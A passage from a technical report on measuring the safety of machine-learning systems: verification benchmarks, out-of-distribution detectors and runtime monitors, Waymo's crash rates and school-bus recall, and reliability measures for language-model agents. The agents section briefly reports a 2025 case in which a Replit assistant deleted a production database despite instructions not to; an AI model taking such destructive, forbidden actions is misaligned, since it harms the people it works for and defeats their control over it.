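| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 | 29 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 137 | 38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 17 | 1 |

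The largest network has the best possible result partly because some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were hard to verify because they contain more complicated operations. None of these percentages is a worst-case accuracy. For the transformers, for example, the benchmark's organisers removed images that an attack could fool and images that a simple method could verify.

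The committee says verification is "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. The VGG-16 result makes that claim doubtful if it refers only to network size, but the claim is fair if it refers to what tools can prove about a large network. The committee also considers it infeasible to scale existing methods to provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, such as large language models.

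A refutation can be as useful as a proof, since it includes an input that violates the property. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of 45 robustness properties and proved none.

Verification tools can be wrong too. One benchmark consists of 50 properties that its creators know to be false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed to prove 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, claimed to prove 18. Both tools received credit for these claims in the published scores. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, an input could violate a property on one computer but not on another. A proof used as safety evidence should therefore be checked by a second tool and account for the arithmetic of the hardware in the car.

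### Why fog is not a small change to the pixels

In the transformer benchmark, each pixel value could change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Fog can easily lighten a dark coat by 80 steps.

A larger radius would not solve this. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 and the road behind them 100. A radius of 20 lets each pixel change by up to 20, so both can become 80, and the pedestrian vanishes from the image. No detector could classify every image within that radius correctly, so no tool could prove that a detector does. Fog changes pixel brightness by large amounts but in a coordinated pattern, while a radius allows every pattern of changes, including ones that no weather produces.

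A robustness radius applies even less to a new kind of vehicle. An image of one isn't an altered version of any test image, so there is no original to measure a change from.

Artificial corruptions are closer to real weather, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a filter can't reproduce that without distance data. The National Academies committee suggests training a generative model to produce realistic changes and then verifying the network against everything that model can produce. The 2025 competition included a small version of this, using handwritten digits slanted by a generative model, and three tools decided all 72 properties. The proofs hold only for changes the generative model can make, so someone has to show that the model's fog resembles real fog.

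Another benchmark used real geometry to test whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tool proved or disproved all 100 properties, but the camera movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verification is much more informative for a network that controls something using a few physical quantities instead of an image. The collision-avoidance networks in the table have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A range of those inputs corresponds to a range of real situations, so a proof can cover part of the operational design domain directly.

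### Scoring a detector of unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can show that a model works in snow, the system can at least try to detect images unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Two measures are common for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

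A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high false alarm rate when it is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 90% of unfamiliar inputs score higher than every familiar one, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as familiar inputs. The AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the detector has to catch half of that 10%, which puts the threshold at the median of the familiar scores and makes the false alarm rate 50%.

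Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A detector tested on photographs of furniture may do much worse on snow. Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

### One true alarm in 527

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among a million inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 1 in 527, are correct.

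At ten images a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 32,000 independent familiar inputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

Whether a false alarm rate of 1 in 527 is acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Frequent false alarms may be tolerable if the system only gives more weight to the radar for a moment, but not if each one triggers emergency braking.

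### No detector can recognise everything unfamiliar

Better algorithms can improve these rates, but only up to a limit. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q that of unfamiliar ones, and let R be the set of inputs on which the detector raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is P(R) and its detection rate is Q(R). If the two distributions differ by at most d in the probability they give to any set, then

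Q(R) ≤ P(R) + d.

If the images from a new city differ from the old ones by d = 0.3, a detector that checks one image at a time with a 5% false alarm rate can flag at most 35% of the new images, whatever algorithm it uses. A detector that checks many images together can do better, because small differences add up.

Developers also don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs a system will encounter. A useful detector has to accept images it has never seen, or it would reject every new photograph. Some of the images it accepts may be of a kind missing from the training data, and if the next unfamiliar situation produces only those, the detection rate is zero. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, but that some can under certain restrictions on what those inputs may be. Anyone who claims a detection rate therefore needs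 to state which unfamiliar inputs it covers.

### Errors are a better target than unfamiliarity

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might prevent few failures. Suppose a model errs on 2% of all inputs, and 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Even if the model is wrong on every unfamiliar input, those inputs account for only 1 error in 200.

Models also get many unfamiliar inputs right. Dario and colleagues built a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and rejects those that appear unreliable. Their monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images on which any of them was extreme compared with the training data. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, but the model had been right on 70% of those. In medium frosted blur the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught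 fewer than a sixth of these errors.

Detecting the model's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs also eases the base-rate problem. If the model errs on 2% of inputs, and a monitor flags 95% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs, 28% of its alarms are right, compared with 0.2% for the detector of unfamiliar inputs.

The best reason to reject unfamiliar inputs, even those the model might get right, is that nobody has tested the model on them. If a model that was never tested in fog happens to be right there, its developers have no evidence that it will stay right. This is a good argument for enforcing the limits of the operational design domain, but it doesn't make unfamiliarity a good measure of how often the model fails.

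Monitors that look for errors can also become less effective when inputs are noisy. Another monitor that Dario and colleagues tested compares values inside the network with those produced during correct detections. On unaltered images, the monitor caught 20% of errors. In heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images, the monitor caught only 6% of errors, presumably because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on.

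### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Any monitor can catch every error by rejecting every input, so a measure of its benefit needs a measure of its cost beside it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. In the simplest version, where every error is equally dangerous, they are shares of all inputs:

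- Safety gain = errors that the monitor rejects
- Residual hazard = errors that the monitor accepts
- Availability cost = right answers that the monitor rejects

Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images, and a monitor rejects 150 of those 200, along with 490 images the model got right. The safety gain is 1.5%, the residual hazard is 0.5% and the availability cost is 4.9%. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's original error rate, which is 2% here.

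Dario and colleagues applied these measures to the two monitors described above and to a third, which checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for landing. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
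| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Numbers inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors reject about half of the errors but also 39% of the right answers, so the error rate on the images they accept falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitor of image properties is barely better than chance on this test, rejecting 20% of the errors and 19% of the right answers.

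Dario and colleagues infer that the monitors complement one another from the fact that their combined gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected errors at random, at the same rates, would together have caught 51% of them, slightly more than the 48% these caught. Dario and colleagues accept that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

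The simple version treats every error and every rejection alike. In their general version, Guerin and colleagues score what happens to the whole system afterwards, with and without the monitor. They tested both versions on a simulated car whose monitor triggers emergency braking. In each of 53 drives, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. Most of the drives included image disturbances such as smoke or sun flare.

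The monitor looked good on individual images, where it caught 76% of the detector's errors and rejected about 9% of the images that the detector had got right. But over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. Availability fell because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive, and with a false alarm rate of 9% per image, a false alarm was likely within the first few seconds.

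A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected all of them, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, which could be over a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged site by site, but only about a third when judged by where the drone came down.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey of this research, likewise stresses evaluating the monitor within the whole system, for example by replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures to compare monitors for driving. These measures are the best available summary of what a monitor does, if developers use them to score the whole system and not just the images.

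### How far diagnostic coverage carries over

Safety engineers already have a measure for checks of this kind. Electronic systems run diagnostics, such as memory tests, and IEC 61508 defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that they detect:

Diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect and λ_DU the rate of those they don't. If a controller has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and its diagnostic coverage is 90%, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The standard grades coverage of 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high.

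The counterpart for a monitor is its safety gain divided by the model's error rate, which Guerin and colleagues point out is the monitor's recall. The three runway monitors together have a recall of 9.7/20.2, or 48%, which would not reach even the low grade. The residual hazard is calculated the same way, as 20.2% × (1 − 0.48) = 10.5%.

The analogy is much weaker for predicting performance. A memory test writes a known pattern and checks that it reads back the same one. A monitor has no correct answer to check the network's output against, because a component that could supply the runway's true position could replace the network.

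Hardware diagnostics also have more time to work than checks for perception errors. A damaged memory cell stays damaged, so an hourly test may find it before it causes harm, whereas a failure to detect a pedestrian has to be caught within a fraction of a second.

Diagnostic coverage also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that rejects every input would have 100% coverage. Leaving out false alarms is reasonable for a memory test that rarely raises one.

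The most serious difference is that a monitor's coverage changes with the conditions. The monitor that inspects the network's internals had a coverage of 20% on unaltered images, 34% on very bright ones and 6% on very noisy ones. An engineer who puts a single figure into a fault tree assumes that the mix of conditions never changes. Engineers can use coverage if they measure it for each condition and take the lowest figure wherever they don't know the mix.

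### SafeML

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for distribution shift by measuring the statistical distance between operating data and training data. One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values have to move to turn one set into the other. For two equally large sets of single numbers, this is the average gap between the values after sorting both sets. If three training images have brightness values of 100, 120 and 140, and three images from the road have values of 40, 70 and 100, the gaps are 60, 50 and 40, and the distance is 50.

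SafeML decides whether a distance is unusually large by repeatedly drawing random samples from the training data and measuring how far each is from the full training set. The p-value is the share of those samples that are at least as far from the full set as the operating data is. A p-value below 0.01 means that fewer than 1 in 100 samples were that far away.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a Bayesian network. They simulated a platoon of self-driving cars closely following a human-driven lead vehicle, with a trained model reading speed-limit signs. Because the true sign is unknown in use, SafeML compared each image with training images of the sign the model had predicted. It raised an alarm if the p-value was too low in any of the three colour channels.

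The Bayesian network combined the alarm with the car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. Without an alarm, it put the probability of a critical failure of the trained model at about 4%. With an alarm, the probability rose to 54% if the car was within the speed limit it had read and 42% if it was not. In both cases, the car switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the system could misread a sign and report a safe state while the car was speeding.

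The study shows that an alarm can change the car's behaviour, but not that the alarms are reliable. It lists ten cases with SafeML, which raised an alarm in all six where the model misread the sign and in two of the four where the model read it correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call such false alarms non-disruptive, but they would be disruptive if they were frequent.

A Bayesian network needs both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and ten selected cases can't establish either. If the model misreads 2% of signs, and SafeML flags every misread sign and half of the others, as it did in the ten cases, an alarm raises the probability of a misread sign only from 2% to 4%. The 54% depends on probabilities built into the network, and the study doesn't compare it with the share of flagged signs that were misread.

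Using SafeML on single images may cause false alarms. One photograph usually has a much narrower range of pixel values than thousands of photographs pooled together, so it can look unusual even if it is ordinary. The method also ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign would make the sign unreadable but leave the photograph's distance from the pooled images unchanged.

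The method would be better suited to comparing a whole day's images from a fleet with the training data. The operator could learn within a day that the cars had started driving on darker roads than those in the training data, although that would be too late to help the first car to do so.

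## Accident rates in service: driverless cars

Once a system has been in wide use for years, engineers can calculate its accident rate directly, without a test set. Driverless taxis are the best example among systems that rely on machine learning, because one operator, Waymo, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

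### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, which estimates how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The rates below are Waymo's, per million miles. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts, so the counts and ranges here were calculated for this report from its published rates and percentages. The calculations assume that the benchmark has no uncertainty.

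| Outcome of the crash | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) |

The rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the benchmark rate, so 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. In the last row, Waymo had three crashes, where 58 would be expected at the benchmark rate. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.62 to 8.77 over this distance. Dividing by 58 gives the range of 0.01 to 0.15. Even at the top of this range, Waymo would have 85% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

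The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, and its table doesn't show which vehicle hit which. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 against a predicted 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

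Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo had already compared crash rates by crash type over the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. That paper also found the largest reduction at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and people.

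Chance no longer plausibly explains Waymo's lower injury rate, so any serious doubt must be about whether the human benchmark is fair.

### How the comparison is built

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were double the true value, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters, compared with the reported 82%.

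The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than people do, and too high if it drives a smaller share. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results don't apply to driving in snow.

The comparison also depends on whether a study counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 of them. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

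Human drivers also don't report every crash. For injury crashes, Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% are not reported to the police, and multiplies the benchmark by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those benchmarks too low and the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

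The serious-injury count may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Only three crashes are confirmed, so one more would raise the rate by a third.

An earlier study also shows how much a single crash can matter. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That 85% reduction is based on three Waymo crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives the reduction in the same study as 80%, which is what a fourth crash would produce.

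The result depends most visibly on how severe a crash must be to count. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, counting any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of the collisions Waymo analysed, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor contacts, so there is no reliable human rate to compare with, and Waymo is right to concentrate on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

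### One rate for many versions of the software

Waymo calculates its accident rates from the combined miles of every software version it has used without a driver. Following Littlewood's advice to treat a program as new after each change would require a separate rate for each version. Waymo argues that dividing the miles would leave too little data for each version, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers commonly group different versions of a technology. More than a third of the miles do date from the first half of 2026.

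A single release may still have driven too few miles to show that it is safe. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, so a release in use for seven weeks covered about 14 million. Even if it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 3/14, or 0.21 per million miles, the same as the human benchmark. For injuries of any severity, 14 million miles is enough, since human drivers would have about 53 such crashes over that distance and Waymo about nine.

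The pooled rate is therefore good evidence about Waymo's development process but much weaker evidence about the software now in the cars. Waymo doesn't claim otherwise. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is safe enough, and later checks those decisions against crash rates.

### Objections and an independent study

A common objection is that the human benchmark includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined the effect of the cars' age in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent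 cars, so newer safety features explain little of the difference.

Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to exclude from the comparison, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo argues that comparing its cars with all current drivers shows how the cars affect road safety. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver would need a comparison with careful drivers.

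Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes have no one in them to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. The reduction in crashes with any airbag deployment is almost the same as the reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reviewed reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers judged that a person would probably have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

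TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Based on the count of 64 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, not allowing for mistakes in judging which crashes to include. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's figure of 82%.

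This agreement is reassuring, but only the study's analysis was independent, because the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for them. Its president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

IIHS's results by city also differ from Waymo's. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. The two analyses cover different periods and severities, so a percentage for one city means little without a description of the crashes counted.

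### What the mileage shows about deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of that, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them in its category of serious injury or worse, which has three crashes, and anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal.

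| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so none of these bounds is low enough to show an improvement on human drivers. Even the worst case would rule out a rate more than about 2.6 times the human one. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers deaths on all American roads, while the bounds apply to fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, mostly on city streets. A higher human rate on those streets would make it easier for Waymo to show an improvement.

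No published result shows with statistical significance that Waymo reduces deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for such a result, and IIHS announced no finding on deaths.

How many more miles Waymo needs depends on how safe its cars are. Suppose they cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. They would then have an 87% chance of having two or fewer fatal crashes in their first 580 million miles or so, which would be few enough to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the early 2026 pace of just under four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that mileage in about a year and a half.

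Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces other people's reactions. They also cover only crashes that people caused, and a driverless car may cause different ones.

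### Failures around stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Its cars had long had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The change to one function had made an older one dangerous, which shows that updates other than retraining can also cause unexpected failures.

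On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. Waymo dates the first known case to the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Atlanta incident on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened already, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

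Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

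The violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software had detected uncertainty and used its fallback, but the assistant made the mistake, so the November correction could not have prevented it.

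Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 violations by the time the Safety Board opened its investigation on 23 January. On the same day, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into that collision, which is separate from the school-bus cases.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

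Neither statement shows how well the correction worked. Waymo drove more than 100 million miles between the correction and June 2026, compared with perhaps 18 million between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the correction. If the violation rate per mile had fallen by 80%, slightly more than half of the violations would still have occurred after the correction. Waymo's lack of citations since March is also weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to have recorded the violation.

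Nobody can calculate the probability of failure on demand without knowing how often the cars encounter a stopped school bus. The 12 citations fell within seven weeks, in which the fleet drove about 14 million miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, the fleet had 1,400 encounters and failed in at least 0.9% of them. If it meets one every 1,000 miles, the fleet failed in at least 0.09%. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle, but Waymo's safety data page doesn't give it.

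None of these failures affects the crash rates in the first table, because none caused a collision. If each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, 12 passes would have had only about a 1.2% chance of hitting one. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The school-bus failures support his objection to relying on the totals, though they don't make the totals wrong.

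Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Five other cars passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall. Waymo's cars quite possibly do this less often than people. But a systematic failure can recur in every car with the same software, so a company can prevent many violations at once by correcting it or by restricting where and when the cars drive. NHTSA records that in another 2026 recall, over software that could drive into closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Austin requested a similar restriction, a pause during school travel times.

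### Indicators that accumulate faster than crashes

Measuring a crash rate takes a long time. To know a rate to within 10% at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about (1.96/0.1)² = 384 events. At Waymo's injury crash rate, its cars would have to drive about 570 million miles to have that many injury crashes. If the cars braked hard once every 1,000 miles, the fleet would record 384 cases in less than a day. Engineers call such frequent events leading indicators, because a change in how often they happen may give early warning of a change in harm.

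Such a warning is reliable only if the connection between the indicator and the harm stays the same. For near misses,

Crash rate = (rate of near misses and crashes together) × (share of them that end in a crash).

If a new release halves the combined rate but triples the share of events that end in a crash, the crash rate rises by 50% even though the indicator improves.

Waymo's data show that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes among human drivers may not hold for its cars. The human benchmark has one crash with serious injury or death for about every 18 injury crashes. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, about ten would have been that serious, but only three were. If ten were the true expectation, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1%. Estimating serious harm from injury crashes would therefore have overstated it in this case, and another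 indicator could just as easily understate it.

Disengagements have the weakest connection with harm. A disengagement happens when a human safety driver takes over from the automation or the system hands back control. The number depends on how cautious the drivers are and how difficult the roads are, so a company can lower it by testing on easy streets. Only some takeovers prevent a crash, and identifying them requires simulating what the car would have done otherwise. Disengagements also can't be counted once there is no safety driver. The nearest replacement is a car's request for remote help, but on 12 January the remote help was the problem.

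Hard braking is easy to record, but it doesn't reliably indicate unsafe driving. A car should brake hard when a child runs out from behind a van, and a car that fails to see the child may not brake at all. A car that rolls past a school bus at 5 mph doesn't brake hard either, so a count of hard braking would not have included that failure.

Near misses are closer to actual harm than traffic violations are. Engineers often define them by time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Studies that film ordinary people driving have generally found that drivers with more near misses also have more crashes. The ratio of near misses to crashes has to be measured again for driverless cars, possibly after each major change to their software. Near-miss counts also leave out some dangerous driving, such as illegally passing a school bus when no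 child happens to be crossing.

Safety performance indicators would have been much better suited to the school-bus failures. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, uses this term for measurements that check whether a claim in a safety case remains true. If a company claims that its cars stay stopped for at least 99.99% of school buses with the stop arm out, the indicator is the share of those encounters in which a car moves off too early. Twelve violations in 14,000 encounters would contradict that claim, which allows an average of only 1.4, even if no collision had occurred.

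This indicator is linked to harm by argument rather than by statistics. Children cross in front of stopped buses, so a car that passes one is dangerous whether or not it hits anyone. This makes the indicator useful for events too rare to appear in crash data, but a company can monitor only the claims it has thought to make. In May 2026, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA because, on faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Counting school-bus violations could not have revealed that fault.

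## Reliability measures for language-model agents

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. For an agent, both failure and the equivalent of distance are harder to define. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a program that runs code.

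The same request can also lead to different results. An agent may approve an airline refund on one run and refuse it on the next. For a deterministic image model, the probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs on which it errs. An agent has a separate success probability pₜ for each task t, so

Probability of failure = Σ (1 − pₜ) Pr(t), summed over all tasks t,

where Pr(t) is how often the task occurs in use.

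Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that anyone can apply such a formula to agents yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. A general assistant can meet any web page, tool or request, so it has no fixed operational profile, and its environment changes whenever a company updates a website the assistant uses. These are good reasons not to quote a failure rate for a general assistant, but they are much weaker for an agent that only handles refunds for one airline, which has records of past requests and written rules on who is owed what.

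Failures also vary widely in severity. A file-management agent may put a document in the wrong folder, or it may permanently delete it. In 2025, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and they recommend measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only its final result.

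### Succeeding every time or at least once

Suppose agent A always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Their average success rates are the same, but a company can find the tasks that agent A can't do and give them to people. Two measures distinguish the agents:

- pass^k = the average of pₜᵏ, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed
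- pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |

The second measure, pass@k, suits work that is easy to check, such as a program with thorough tests, because the user can keep whichever run worked. For refunds, pass^k is more relevant because every run affects a customer.

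Raising an observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k. If an agent succeeds in s of n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(s, k)/C(n, k), the fraction of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 4 successes in 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6, while squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64.

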